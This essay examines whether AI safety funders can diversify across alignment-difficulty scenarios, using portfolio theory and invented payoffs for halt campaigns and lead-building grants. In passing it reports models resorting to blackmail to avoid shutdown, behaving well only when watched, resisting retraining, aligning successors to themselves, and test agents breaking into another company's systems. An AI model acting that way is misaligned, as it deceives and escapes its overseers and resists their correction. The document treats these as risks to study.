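# Sign-reversing interventions and the limits of diversification in AI safety funding

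## Alignment difficulty and the idea of a safety portfolio

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, reliably do what their developers intend. Companies, governments and philanthropic foundations fund work on it, and related work such as drafting laws or campaigning for slower AI development. People who do this work disagree about how hard alignment is. Some expect current methods to carry over, with care, to much more powerful systems. Others think no known method would, and that the only safe course is not to build such systems until one exists. A funder who cannot tell who is right may want to divide money between the two possibilities, as an investor divides savings among many companies. This is a problem when a grant that does good in one case does harm in the other.

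Suppose a foundation splits $20 million equally between a campaign for an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems and a policy institute that opposes any such halt and argues for letting careful developers move fast. If alignment is hard, the campaign does a lot of good by gaining time, and the institute does an equal amount of harm. If alignment is easy, the campaign delays new medicines and other benefits without improving safety, and the institute offsets that harm. The foundation has funded something that helps in either case, but the two grants cancel out in both, so its $20 million has no net effect.

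Real grants are rarely so directly opposed, but Herd and cousin_it (2026) note in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that substantial money and effort now go to both options in their title. However, alignment research is not the reverse of a slowdown as the institute is the reverse of the campaign, and much depends on how closely real pairs of grants resemble the invented one.

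### The terms, with numbers

An *intervention* is anything a funder can pay for in order to change how AI turns out, such as research, advocacy, policy work or a new organisation. Its *payoff* is the difference that funding it makes. The payoff depends on *alignment difficulty*, or how hard it is to make very capable AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

For simplicity, this example assumes that alignment difficulty has only two values. In the *hard world*, present methods are far from enough to align advanced AI. In the *easy world*, they largely suffice. Payoffs are in points of value per $10 million grant, with the hard world listed first. The campaign for a halt scores (+10, −5) and the institute scores (−10, +5). These figures are invented for illustration.

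The foundation does not know which world it is in. Its *credence* in the hard world, *h*, is the probability it gives to being in that world. Nobody can look up the correct *h* in a table of past cases. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of one of the main methods for aligning current models, made the same point about his own estimate of the risk that AI systems take over, saying that any such number expresses "someone's subjective opinion" (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

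With a credence in hand, the foundation can work out an *expected value*, the average of the payoffs, each weighted by the credence in its world:

expected value = *h* × (payoff in the hard world) + (1 − *h*) × (payoff in the easy world)

At *h* = 0.4, the campaign has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = +1 point, and the institute has one of −1. At *h* = 0.2, the campaign's expected value is −2 and the institute's is +2. Whether either grant alone is a good bet depends on how difficult the foundation thinks alignment is. Together, the two grants have an expected value of zero whatever *h* is.

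### Why the difficulty is unknown

Today's AI systems behave fairly well in tests, but people who agree on this still disagree about what will follow. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests its systems. One AI model sets up a scenario meant to tempt the system into misbehaving, and a second model judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly over six months of 2025. After a few additions to the training material, models essentially stopped resorting to things like blackmail to avoid being shut down. Leike is more optimistic than ever, but he still considers the alignment of systems that outstrip human understanding unsolved, because so many current methods rely on people reading and checking what a model does.

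His colleague Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers the same good behaviour but still gives substantial credence to worlds where alignment is hard. He argues that the real sources of difficulty have mostly not arrived yet. Models are not yet too clever for people to oversee, and developers have done little long-horizon training on tasks like running a business, where a system is rewarded for gathering resources and influence. At the start of 2024 he gave that kind of training a 20 to 25 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and it still worries him most.

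In the discussion under *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, a reader set out the case for an easy world. Developers can fail many times and learn from it, as bridge builders do, and each aligned model can help align a slightly more capable successor. Hubinger replied that a misaligned model does not need to be strong enough to seize power. If developers use it to design the next model, it could align that model to itself and leave the takeover to the more intelligent successor. The two differ largely over whether people would catch a misaligned model before it helped design the next one, and no test on current systems fully settles that.

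In 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers build as fast as they can. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible, but agreeing to do so may be*, Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Neither figure can be used as an estimate of *h*, because careless developers could cause a disaster even if alignment were solvable, and governments could prevent one even if alignment were hard by stopping the work in time.

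### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's strategy starts from this uncertainty. The company's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, divides the range of possible difficulty into three scenarios.

In the *optimistic* scenario, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe because existing techniques largely suffice. Anthropic's two examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, and Constitutional AI, which replaces much of the human rating with ratings from an AI system that follows written principles. The remaining risks are larger versions of present ones, such as deliberate misuse, or harm from automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic thinks its work matters least in this scenario. It would speed up the beneficial uses of advanced AI and reduce some near-term harms,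 and the company might turn towards helping policymakers.

In the *intermediate* scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can avert it. Anthropic would then try to identify the dangers and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. At the easier end of this range, it expects to make substantial progress by refining methods like Constitutional AI. At the harder end, it considers mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network into steps that people can follow, the most promising approach.

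In the *pessimistic* scenario, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they must not build one. Anthropic's role would be to collect evidence that safety techniques fail and sound the alarm, so that the world's institutions can prevent the development of dangerous AI. If the situation is nearly that bad, Anthropic might instead support halting AI progress while safety research continues. The company argues that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so people should always act as though the bad case may be real until there is sufficient evidence against it.

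### One programme for all three

Anthropic's "portfolio approach" is a single research programme that the company claims can be useful in all three scenarios, rather than a separate project for each. The programme aims to develop better techniques for making AI systems safe and better ways of testing how safe a system is. If alignment is easy, the techniques help developers train beneficial systems and the tests demonstrate that those systems are safe. In the intermediate case, the techniques may avert a catastrophe. If the problem has no solution, the failure of the techniques is a key sign of that, and the tests make it possible to convince everyone else of it.

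In terms of payoffs, Anthropic claims a score above zero in every world, with the largest in the middle. Any funder should want that, but whether it is possible depends on a risk that Anthropic concedes. The company believes that serious safety research needs the largest models, since the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only at scale, so somebody who cares about safety has to build them. Anthropic grants that research with this motive could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and says that it must make every effort to avoid this. It also says that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It calls the choice a balancing act and does not quantify either side.

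The missing number matters because the same speed-up can be good in one scenario and bad in another. In the optimistic scenario, Anthropic counts the faster arrival of beneficial uses among the good effects of its alignment work. In the pessimistic scenario, where nobody should build very advanced AI, a speed-up is harmful, and a large enough one would make the programme's overall payoff negative. Anthropic also sells the models, which is a reason to want an outside estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives an unfavourable one in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic's participation draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as into better safety practice, and that the harm outweighs the benefit for anyone who finds the practice inadequate. In the essay Mowshowitz discusses, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,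 holds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". That may be true in the first two scenarios, but in the pessimistic one it can be true only if the choices include stopping development.

### Ten levels, and why two worlds will mostly do

Chris Olah of Anthropic later drew the range of difficulty as a diagram with five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs. NP (a famous unsolved problem in the theory of computation) and impossible. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates that steam engine safety took roughly 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme about 3.5 million, while AI safety has had about 10,000 so far. These estimates came from language models and are good for orders of magnitude at best. The post places alignment somewhere between steam engines and Apollo. It argues that the difficulty matters to funders because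 an Apollo-sized problem would justify far more money for research, and a near-impossible one would justify an enforced pause.

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turns Olah's diagram into a scale that gives, for each level, the technique that would be enough for alignment. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), groups the levels into three bands.

| Levels | What would be enough | What failure looks like |
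|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Almost nothing special (1), RLHF (2) or Constitutional AI (3) | A system learns a near miss of the intended goal without hiding it; ordinary testing and patching usually work |
| 4–7 | Supervision of AI on problems that people cannot judge unaided (4), the same with AI research help (5) or with tools that inspect a model's inner workings (6), or dangerous experiments on contained systems (7) | A system behaves well while it expects to be caught, and at the top of the band resists retraining |
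| 8–10 | Theory that comes before the systems do (8), a replacement for deep learning (9), or nothing (10) | Abilities jump, methods that held for weaker systems fail, and there is one chance to get it right |

The 2023 post tentatively describes the steps from level 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 as especially large, and places the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3. The easy world therefore corresponds roughly to levels 1–3, and the hard world to the levels above.

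Grouping the ten levels into two worlds does not change an expected value, provided that each world's payoff is the credence-weighted average of the payoffs at its levels. Suppose the foundation gives credence 0.6 to levels 1–3 and 0.2 to each of the other two bands, and that the campaign for a halt is worth −5, +6 and +14 points in the three bands. Its expected value is 0.6 × (−5) + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 14 = +1. This matches the two-world figure, because the +10 used there is the average of 6 and 14. If the institute undoes the campaign's effect at every level, the pair is still worth zero, however many levels there are.

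The average leaves out how credence is spread across the bands. If some credence moves from the top band to the middle one, so that they hold 0.1 and 0.3, the foundation's *h* is still 0.4, but the campaign's expected value drops to −3 + 1.8 + 1.4 = +0.2. Two funders with the same *h* can thus reasonably disagree about the same grant. The follow-up post sketches four example distributions of credence over the ten levels, one of them with two peaks, and its advice depends on the distribution. For instance, people whose credence is mostly at low levels should improve the next technique in line, while those with the two-peaked view also have reason to fund theoretical work on very hard alignment.

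A model with only two worlds also can't represent an intervention that does most of its good at intermediate difficulty, where Anthropic expects its own research to matter. It also treats difficulty as something the funder can guess at but not change. The follow-up post argues that difficulty depends partly on how developers build their systems, since Constitutional AI might be enough for a language model but fail for an equally capable system that learned mainly by trial and error. A grant that steers developers towards the first kind of system would therefore change *h*.

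*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* states that strategies which are strongly beneficial if alignment is easy are harmful if it is hard, and in extreme cases catastrophic. Diversification protects a saver because investments seldom all fall together and most can be expected to grow. A funder who spreads grants across difficulty scenarios may instead hold only pairs of bets whose gains and losses cancel out. It is therefore unclear whether diversification protects the funder against a wrong guess about alignment difficulty, and if it does, which grants would do so.

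## Why ordinary diversification works

People spread their savings for two unrelated reasons. Large swings frighten them, so they will give up some average gain for a steadier result. A holding may also earn less on each further dollar, so that past some point the next dollar does better elsewhere. In *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (2014), the bloggers Ozy and Scott disagreed about how far charity needs to diversify, and Scott complained that Ozy had conflated the two reasons, which Scott called "disaster aversion" and "low-hanging fruit".

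### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person prefers outcomes that are less spread out. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) gives the example of someone who would rather have 50 units of a good for certain than an even chance of 25 or 75, although the average is the same. The standard explanation is diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each extra unit adds less to a person's welfare than the one before, so losing 25 units hurts more than gaining 25 helps.

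*Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952) begins with an investor who cares only about expected return. That investor has no reason to diversify, because putting everything into the security with the highest expected return is at least as good as any mix. If several securities tie for the highest, any mix of them is equally good. Markowitz rejected this rule because it never favours diversification, which he thought was obviously sensible. He replaced it with a rule that treats expected return as good and *variance* as bad. Variance is the average squared distance of a return from its expected value, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the same units as the return.

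The expected return of a mix is just the weighted average of the expected returns of its parts. Variance works differently, because it depends on whether the parts move together. The general formula, which LINDO's *Markowitz Portfolio Selection Model* reproduces, adds up *X*ᵢ*X*ⱼσᵢⱼ over every pair of assets. Here *X* is the fraction of the money in an asset and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of two assets, meaning their correlation times their two standard deviations. With two assets the sum comes to

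variance = *X*₁²σ₁² + *X*₂²σ₂² + 2*X*₁*X*₂ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations and ρ is the correlation, which runs from −1 (the assets always move in opposite directions) to +1 (they always move together). Take two shares, each with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and put half the money in each:

| Correlation | Expected return of the mix | Standard deviation of the mix |
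|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5% | 10% |
| +0.5 | 5% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 5% | 7.1% |
| −0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| −1 | 5% | 0% |

Markowitz shows that mixing two portfolios of equal variance never raises the variance, and lowers it unless their correlation is exactly +1. If the two portfolios also have the same expected return, the investor gets a steadier result without giving up any expected return.

Diversification depends less on the number of holdings than on how closely they move together. In Markowitz's example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is less well diversified than one of the same size spread across railways, utilities, mines and factories, because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time. If every pair of railway shares had a correlation of 0.5 and each share had a standard deviation of 10%, a portfolio of sixty would still have a standard deviation of 7.1%, and adding more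 would barely reduce it. *Markowitz Revisited* (Markowitz, 1976) calls this limit the "law of the average covariance". Ten equally volatile shares from ten industries, with correlations of 0.2, would have a portfolio standard deviation of 5.3%.

### Diminishing returns

Diminishing returns can justify diversification even without uncertainty or risk aversion. Suppose a foundation with $20 million knows exactly what two charities would do with it. The first $10 million would produce 8 points of value at charity A or 6 at charity B, and a second $10 million would produce 4 more at A or 3 more at B. Giving everything to A yields 12 points, and splitting the money equally yields 14.

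An ordinary saver can usually buy a few more shares in a large company without noticeably changing what each share earns. But a large foundation in a small field soon faces diminishing returns, because the field has a limited number of good projects and people able to run them.

### What a bad holding can cost

A share's value cannot fall below zero, and shareholders do not have to pay a bankrupt company's debts. Somebody who puts $100 into a company can therefore lose at most $100, and somebody who divides the money equally among twenty companies loses a twentieth of it when one fails. The variance formula does not depend on this limit. Markowitz also rules out short sales, in which an investor borrows a share, sells it and must later buy it back at the market price. If the price rises, the investor can lose far more than the original stake.

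A grant has no such floor. If alignment is easy, the campaign for a halt scores −5, so it leaves the world worse off than if the foundation had left its $10 million in the bank. The harm could be worth more than $10 million, and it has no upper limit.

Some grants do behave like shares. Suppose grant P pays for theoretical research that only very hard alignment problems call for, and grant Q trains small developers in the safety methods that already exist, which helps only if those methods suffice. With the hard world first, P pays (4, 0) and Q pays (0, 2) per $10 million. These are also invented figures, and they assume that neither grant has any side effects. A foundation with $20 million could divide it like this:

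| To P | To Q | Hard world | Easy world | Expected value at *h* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | – | 8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| $15m | $5m | 6 | 1 | 3.0 |
| $10m | $10m | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| $5m | $15m | 2 | 3 | 2.6 |
| – | $20m | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |

No row contains a negative number, and no other split would produce one. If a fraction *s* of the money goes to P, the payoffs per $10 million are 4*s* in the hard world and 2(1 − *s*) in the easy world, and neither is negative when *s* is between 0 and 1. Any split that funds both does some good in both worlds. At worst, a single grant is wasted, and the foundation loses the chance to spend that money on something better. With $6.7 million for P and $13.3 million for Q, the foundation would get the same 2.7 points in either world.

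The even split makes the outcome certain, but at *h* = 0.4 its expected value is 0.4 points lower than that of giving everything to P, which is the best plan on average. Whether a foundation should accept this loss depends on whether it has any reason to dislike risk.

### Negative correlation and hedges

As the variance table shows, negative correlation reduces the spread of a portfolio's returns, but it doesn't change the average. Consider three pairs of assets in a world with two equally likely states, where the good state for one asset in a pair is the bad state for the other. In the first pair, each asset gains 20% in its good state and loses 10% in its bad state, so a portfolio split equally between them gains 5% for certain. In the second, each asset gains or loses 15%, and an equal split returns exactly zero. In the third, each gains 10% or loses 20%, and an equal split loses 5% for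 certain. The variance formula treats the three pairs alike because each pair has a correlation of −1 and all six assets have a standard deviation of 15%. If every asset in a portfolio has a positive expected return, so does the portfolio, and negative correlation makes that gain more certain. If every asset has an expected return of zero or less, negative correlation makes it more certain that the portfolio won't gain.

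People nevertheless buy things that lose money on average. A homeowner may pay $4,000 a year to insure against a 1% annual chance of losing a $300,000 house, though the average payout is $3,000 a year. Investors do the same with put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date, so it pays off if the share falls below that price and expires worthless if the share stays above it.

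Suppose a share costs $100 and will go to $130 or $80 with equal probability, and a put that allows a sale at $100 costs $12. The put returns $20 if the share falls and nothing if it rises, so on average it loses $2. Combined with the share, it does this:

| | Share rises | Share falls | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share alone | +$30 | −$20 | +$5 | $25 |
| Put alone | −$12 | +$8 | −$2 | $10 |
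| Share and put | +$18 | −$12 | +$3 | $15 |

The investor gives up $2 of average gain to cut the worst loss from $20 to $12. This is a *hedge*, a holding bought because it pays off where the others lose, even if it loses elsewhere. In a diversified portfolio, by contrast, each part is worth owning for its own sake, and the steadier result comes at no extra cost. A hedge does have a cost, so it makes sense only for a buyer who dislikes risk and whose other holdings earn enough to cover it. The put alone would be a poor purchase because it loses money on average, and Markowitz points out that an investor who likes expected return and dislikes variance refuses even a bet that breaks even on average. Similarly, a grant that does harm in one world can serve as a hedge only if the foundation's other grants do enough good there.

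### Whether donors should diversify at all

In a *Slate* column, *Giving your all*, the economist Landsburg (1997) argued that an ordinary donor should give everything to one charity. Suppose a donor plans to give $100 to the aid organisation CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, then hears that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE. Few people would respond by skipping CARE and giving to the Cancer Society instead. But if the stranger's $100 does not move CARE from the top of the list, the donor's own $100 should not either, so tomorrow's money should also go to CARE. Landsburg suspects that people who spread their gifts often do it for the good feeling of having helped many causes.

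The good each charity would do with one more dollar depends on the size of charities' budgets. A small gift hardly changes these amounts, so it does the most good if all of it goes to the charity where the amount is highest. Uncertainty doesn't change this, because the amounts are already averages over what might happen. A donor with $1,000 who sets *h* at 0.4 expects each of those dollars to do a third more good at P than at Q. The argument fails only when the gift is large enough to use up the best opportunities.

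Landsburg's donor, like the investor Markowitz dismissed, cares only about the average outcome. Markowitz rejected the rule of maximizing the average because it gives no reason to diversify. Landsburg accepts the rule and concludes that donors who diversify are making a mistake or pleasing themselves. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?*, written for ordinary donors, likewise rejects splitting donations to show support for every charity one likes. It argues that people who believe in a mission should want somebody to accomplish it, so they should fund whoever does that best.

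Buchak disagrees, because she thinks a reasonable person may dislike risk in the good itself, and not only in money. In her theory an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. In one of her examples the weight is the square of the probability. With that weighting and *h* = 0.4, the $20 million foundation would value giving everything to P at 8 × 0.16 = 1.28 points and everything to Q at 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. The even split guarantees 2 points and adds 2 more with probability 0.4, so the foundation would value it highest, at 2 + 2 × 0.16 = 2.32.

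Buchak also considers people who cannot settle on one probability, which seems to describe anyone trying to put a number on alignment difficulty. If a foundation can say only that *h* is between 0.2 and 0.6, and judges each plan by its lowest expected value in that range, then either grant alone gets 1.6 points and the even split gets 2.4.

Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that people may be cautious with their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. A second objection is that Buchak's weighting favoured the split because it considered only the foundation's own contribution and ignored the rest of the world. Suppose instead that without the foundation the hard world would be worth 100 points and the easy world 1,000. The hard world is then the bad outcome whatever the foundation does, so a cautious agent should care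 most about improving it. With the same squared weights, giving everything to P scores 429.1, splitting evenly scores 427.3 and giving everything to Q scores 425.4. Here, risk aversion about how the world goes favours giving everything to P. Only a funder who minds having personally made no difference has a reason to split, and this seems a poor reason to give up 0.4 points of expected good.

### Large funders and worldview diversification

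The best-known case for splitting money between causes comes from Open Philanthropy, a large funder that claims to be neutral about risk. Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) why it gave to causes as different as global health, farm animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. He uses *worldview* to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. The foundation estimated that campaigns against battery cages could spare over 200 hens from confinement per dollar. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, such campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charity. If chickens do not suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns do no good.

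Karnofsky accepts most of Landsburg's premises. Investors fear bankruptcy, but he sees no special penalty for a foundation that ends up "failing to do any good", so it can bet on its best guess. His reply requires that the foundation be so uncertain that several worldviews look roughly equally promising, and that it face strongly diminishing returns. For causes like farm animal welfare or AI risk, he guessed in 2016 that a funder could cover the best opportunities with tens of millions of dollars a year, and that beyond this, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

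A footnote to *Worldview diversification* gives an example with ten worldviews. With a given budget, the best would do 5X good and the other nine would do X each. Funding all ten does 14X, while putting all ten budgets into the best does only 10X because of diminishing returns. This is the low-hanging fruit argument, and uncertainty matters only because it makes the worldviews similar enough in expected value for the argument to work. Karnofsky says that the argument fails if one worldview is orders of magnitude better than the rest, and that he would not recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year. So he and Landsburg differ mostly in the size of donor they have in mind. Snowden also thinks that the best reasons for giving to several charities apply to large grant-making institutions.

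He also argues that people with different values, bargaining before they knew who would end up rich, might agree that the rich one should put something into everybody's favourite cause. Another of his arguments is that staff who know several fields can move money quickly if the foundation changes its mind. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, puts most weight on the idea that some values have no common scale, so nobody can say which worldview does more good. That idea matters less for alignment difficulty, which is a dispute about facts. Two people can agree completely about what would be good and still fund different things because one expects alignment to be hard and the other expects it to be easy. The arguments that carry over are diminishing returns and the ability to change course.

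Karnofsky's numbers also leave out harm, since the worst value in his example is zero. In a second footnote he supposes that the foundation has misjudged two of the ten worldviews, without knowing which, and that one is really worth 1,000X and the other 0. Funding all ten is then worth at least 1,008X. Funding only the apparent best has an expected value of 208X, with a one in ten chance that it is the worldview worth 1,000X. Coefficient Giving's statement likewise describes a cause that a moral assumption has ruled out as "worthless", like a share in a failed company.

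Suppose that the bad worldview does damage instead, and that ten times the money does twice the damage, just as it does twice the good:

| True value of the bad worldview | Fund all ten | Bet on the apparent best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,008X | 208X |
| −500X | 508X | 108X |
| −1,000X | 8X | 8X |
| −1,500X | −492X | −92X |

A foundation that funds all ten worldviews is certain to fund both the great one and the harmful one. A foundation that picks one worldview has a one-in-ten chance of funding either, but with twice the effect. Spreading the money therefore multiplies both the expected good and the expected harm by five. Karnofsky's conclusion still holds when there is some harm, but only as long as the hidden damage is smaller than the hidden benefit.

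The case for diversification is more sensitive to grants that interfere with one another. The 14X example adds up the ten results as if no grant affected the other nine. Ten grants can have ninety such effects, counting both directions. If each effect undid just 0.05X of good, the total loss would be 4.5X, and the diversified foundation would get 9.5X instead of 14X, slightly less than if it had funded only the best worldview.

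For the causes Karnofsky had in mind, it is reasonable to assume that a grant's worst outcome is close to zero impact. If hens turn out not to matter, the money spent on freeing them from cages did little good, but it did not worsen the problems other grants address, such as malaria. An AI strategy based on the wrong guess about alignment difficulty can do harm if, as the ten-level scale describes, some strategies help when alignment is easy and harm when it is hard.

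## Interventions that help in one difficulty world and harm in the other

An intervention is *sign-reversing* if its payoff is positive in one difficulty world and negative in the other. The campaign for a halt, at (+10, −5), and the institute that opposes it, at (−10, +5), are both sign-reversing. An intervention is *sign-stable* if its payoff is zero or positive in every difficulty world the funder considers, as with theoretical research at (4, 0) or safety training for small developers at (0, 2). A grant that does harm in one world and no good in the other fits neither definition, and a funder can turn it down.

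A grant's payoff is the difference between the world with the grant and the same world without it, so its sign depends on what other people would have done anyway. If a company would have done the research regardless, funding it has a payoff near zero, however valuable or dangerous the research is.

Sign reversal is easy to confuse with three other ways a grant can go wrong, one of which is waste. The theoretical research is wasted in the easy world because it has no effect there, whereas the campaign makes that world worse.

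An intervention can also do harm through an unknown side effect. Suppose a course for new safety researchers has a 60% chance of being worth +3 points and a 40% chance of being worth −2, because some graduates may end up speeding up AI development instead. If these odds are the same in both worlds, the expected value is +1 in each. The foundation could not find out whether the course helps by learning how hard alignment is, though it might by following up the graduates. Ordinary diversification works well here, since ten unrelated grants with these odds would do harm overall only about 5% of the time. At *h* = 0.4, ten campaigns for a halt would do harm 60% of the time, the same as one campaign, because they all depend on how hard alignment is.

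Funders can also disagree for moral reasons about whether an intervention helps or harms. A campaign against battery cages frees hens and may make eggs more expensive. Two people can agree about both effects and still disagree about whether the campaign does good, because only one of them thinks a hen's suffering matters.

The sign of a real grant can depend on values as well as on how hard alignment is. Helping one country lead in AI, for example, may do good or harm depending on both alignment difficulty and whether that country should have so much power. To isolate the effect of difficulty, a funder can hold their values fixed and ask whether learning how hard alignment is would change whether they expect the grant to do good or harm.

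### Halting development and building a lead

The real policies closest to the invented pair are halting development of the most capable (*frontier*) AI systems and trying to put one cautious developer or country ahead of its rivals.

In the hard world, a halt helps because governments cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, so nobody builds a system that people cannot control. Researchers gain years to find a method that works or to establish that none does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses this reasoning to propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It treats a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable and holds that alignment research is too immature, and the problem too difficult, for any plan that goes ahead with development now.

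In the easy world, the same cap holds back systems that would have been safe. Patients wait longer for medicines, and defenders for tools against cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Meanwhile, chips keep improving, so developers may make several years' progress at once when the cap ends.

A lead helps in the easy world because a cautious developer builds a very capable system first, can align it with existing methods, and can then use it to strengthen defences before anyone careless or hostile has a comparable one. In the hard world, the developer still builds the system first, but it does not do what the developer intends. The attempt to get ahead also makes rivals hurry, which leaves everyone with less time for safety research and more reason to skimp on it.

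Nobody has tested any of these four chains from end to end. The claim that a halt helps in the hard world looks the most secure, but mostly because it follows from the definition of that world. If no available method can control a system, it is better not to build it. It is far less clear whether a campaign could bring about a lasting halt. A lead adds little harm in the hard world if a careless rival would have built the same system in the same month. The claim that a halt does harm in the easy world is the least secure of the four. An AI system that does exactly what its user intends can still help that user make a weapon, so extra time may be worth having even when alignment is easy.

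### Ranking three strategies by difficulty and timeline

The fullest attempt to relate such policies to alignment difficulty is *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024). It compares three strategies for governing transformative AI, defined as systems that can replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

Under *Cooperative Development*, national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and those developers spread defensive technologies before dangerous ones become common. Under *Strategic Advantage*, the United States or a small group of allies takes over its AI companies, in law or in effect, and races to a dominant position. Under *Global Moratorium*, an international body controls large training runs and stops development above some level of capability until it is safe to continue. The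 article names Anthropic, Christiano and Karnofsky among the supporters of Cooperative Development, the writers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Samuel Hammond as supporters of Strategic Advantage, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group PauseAI as supporters of a moratorium.

The preferred strategy depends on how hard alignment is, on the ten-level scale, and on the *timeline*, or how long it will take to develop transformative AI:

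| Alignment difficulty | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (levels 1–3) | Strategic Advantage, but a moratorium gains ground if only two or three years remain | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate (levels 4–7) | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage around levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
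| Very hard (levels 8–10) | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium, most clearly under 10 years | Cooperative Development |

SammyDMartin and colleagues think a race becomes a "suicide race" if alignment is very hard and time is short, because any system would seek power for itself and it would no longer matter who builds it. If more than twenty years remain, they think even very hard alignment does not yet call for a moratorium, because researchers may find a safer kind of AI and campaigners would use up their political influence too early.

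These rankings are the writers' judgements, with no data behind them. The writers assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader begins roughly indifferent between them, an assumption they call unrealistic. They think Cooperative Development carries the fewest risks of its own and a moratorium is the least likely to happen. Past moratoria on bioweapons and human cloning had some success, but the writers acknowledge that AI differs from those technologies in important ways.

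The method also compares the strategies only with one another, so a low rank does not imply a negative payoff. Suppose that in the easy world Cooperative Development would be worth 6 points, Strategic Advantage 4 and a moratorium 1, all compared with having no strategy. The moratorium would rank last but still do some good. A grant that led governments to adopt a moratorium instead of Cooperative Development would lose 5 points, but the same grant would gain 1 point if governments would otherwise have had no strategy. To work out a grant's payoff from the ranking, a funder therefore needs to know which strategy the grant would displace.

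The article does claim outright harm in a few places. If transformative AI is decades away, starting a race now speeds up AI progress and worsens international rivalry without securing the advantage any sooner. The article also warns that an attempted moratorium that mainly slows careful developers may be much worse than no attempt.

Splitting difficulty into only two worlds can hide differences within the hard one, as the row for moderate difficulty shows. Suppose a programme to build up one careful developer's lead is worth +5 points at levels 1–3, +4 at levels 4–7 and −24 at levels 8–10. If a funder gives equal credence to the two upper bands, the programme scores (−10, +5), the same as the institute. But the institute does harm at every level above 3, while this programme does harm only at levels 8–10. If the middle band held more than six-sevenths of the credence in the hard world, the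 programme would be positive in both worlds and therefore sign-stable. People who agree that "alignment is hard" can therefore disagree about whether such a lead helps or harms, depending on whether they mean level 5 or level 9.

### What else can change the sign

Even if a funder knew exactly how difficult alignment is, whether a halt or a lead would help or harm could still depend on timelines, rivals, misuse and what would be lost through delay.

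The campaign's −5 in the easy world might consist of −8 for delayed benefits and +3 for the extra time to prepare against misuse. If transformative AI were only two years away, society would have had hardly any time to adapt, and that extra time might be worth +10 instead. The campaign would then score +2 in the easy world and would no longer be sign-reversing. SammyDMartin and colleagues make this point qualitatively, arguing that the overall risk can never be very low on short timelines because they expect the new systems to invent at least some weapons that are easier to use than to defend against.

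The harm from delay can be a reason against a halt. Each year of waiting does more harm if AI would soon cure common diseases. The harm also grows with the length of the halt, and a permanent halt would give up all the benefits of advanced AI.

Rivals' behavior matters most for interventions that build a lead. A developer that is a year ahead can spend that year on safety work without falling behind, which can help in a moderately hard world if a year is enough to solve the problem. This works only if the developer actually pauses to do the work and its rivals have not sped up in response to its lead. A country can get ahead by working faster or by denying its rivals advanced chips. Denying chips does not bring dangerous systems closer, so it avoids the main harm of racing in the hard world, though it may still make a treaty harder to reach.

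Rivals' behaviour depends in turn on what they believe about alignment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to study when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. This depends mainly on how much the state thinks it would lose if it built a system it could not control. A moratorium becomes possible if that loss looks larger than the benefit of winning the race, after allowing for how safe and feasible the technology seems. A smaller benefit from winning also favours a moratorium, as does some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. The paper concludes that competition still dominates, but that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume.

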